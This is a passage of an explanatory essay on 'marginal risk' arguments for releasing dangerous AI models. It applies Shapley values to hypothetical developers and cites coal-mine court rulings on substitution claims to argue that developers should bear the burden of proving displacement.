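These calculations show what difference Alder makes given what Birch does, but not how to divide responsibility for harm the two companies cause together. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker would have changed nothing, because the other four also exposed him. Courts in some places would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise none of them would be liable.

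The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk as "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". One reply was that AI developers don't reason this way, because they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. An example in the same discussion has three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of building a dangerous system, and a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if at least one succeeds. One developer alone creates a risk of 72 percent, a second adds 14.4 percentage points and a third adds 2.88, for a total of 89.28 percent. Each developer can claim to add only 2.88 points, because the other two would carry on without it.

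The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 that avoids this. It calculates how much each member of a group adds in every order in which the members could have joined, then averages the results for each member. Each of these three developers is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley value is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, or 29.76 points. The three shares add up to the full 89.28. Alder and Birch, which together added 8 points to the risk of an attack but reported only 1 each, would have had Shapley values of 4 each.

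In the 24-month example, Alder's model alone would cause 240 units of harm, Birch's alone would cause 270, and both together cause 260.

| Order | Harm added by Alder | Harm added by Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, then Birch | 240 | 20 |
| Birch, then Alder | −10 | 270 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 115 | 145 |

Alder's release prevents 10 units of harm, yet its Shapley value is 115. Both figures are correct. Because Birch will release anyway, hospitals are slightly better off if Alder does too. But Alder's model still helps cause the 260 units of harm, and a court or an insurer dividing the cost between the two companies could reasonably charge Alder for some of it.

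Shapley values can be a poor guide to what to do. In Parfit's story about the trapped miners, four rescuers don't need a fifth, and ten people elsewhere would die without her. If she joined the four anyway, her Shapley value would be 20 lives. The values also depend on who is in the group. If Birch split into two companies that each released the same model, Alder's share of the harm would usually change, even if the total didn't.

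### Who has to prove it

Courts have considered similar claims about coal. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), an American appeals court reviewed four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend two mines producing almost a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau of Land Management had approved the leases partly because it thought refusing them would make no real difference to carbon emissions, since it assumed power companies would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere.

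The judges called this assumption of perfect substitution irrational. The bureau had no good evidence for it, and it conflicted with basic economics. Without such a large source of cheap coal, prices would probably rise, and power companies would burn less. The court ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but didn't cancel the leases.

An Australian court went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), when it refused permission for a coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from other mines. Judge Brian Preston found no proof that other mines would fully replace this one. He added that an unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical project might cause it instead. His other reasons for refusing included the mine's effects on the landscape and local people.

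Other judges have accepted the argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal upheld a finding that power stations would burn the same amount of coal whether or not the proposed Alpha mine went ahead. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to government agencies' environmental reviews, so the Wyoming case might have a different result today.

These rulings don't bind AI developers, but the economic reasoning still applies. When Alder releases a model, it gives users another choice and may push prices down, so total use probably rises. Displacement is therefore likely to be less than 100 percent, and a developer that claims full displacement should have to show why.

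The developer is also the right party to carry this burden because it gains from the release and knows its own model best. According to Williams and colleagues, before a company can safely lower its safeguards to match a rival's, it must show that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Even judging one's own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them.

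A company that weakens its safeguards may also face legal trouble, because its earlier precautions would make it hard to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Before it decides, Alder should therefore write down its forecast of Birch's release date, its evidence for that date and its estimate of displacement. Outsiders could then check the forecast against what Birch does. NIST similarly recommends comparing past risk assessments with what later happened. Reviewers need checking too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports falsifying three of the twelve probabilities given to a cybersecurity expert to estimate, along with the reasons for them, to test the review process.

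Nobody can prove what a rival will do, so regulators who demanded certainty would block useful releases as well as dangerous ones. They could instead ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. For example, if Birch turns out to be a year away, Alder can still withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't withdraw weights it has published.
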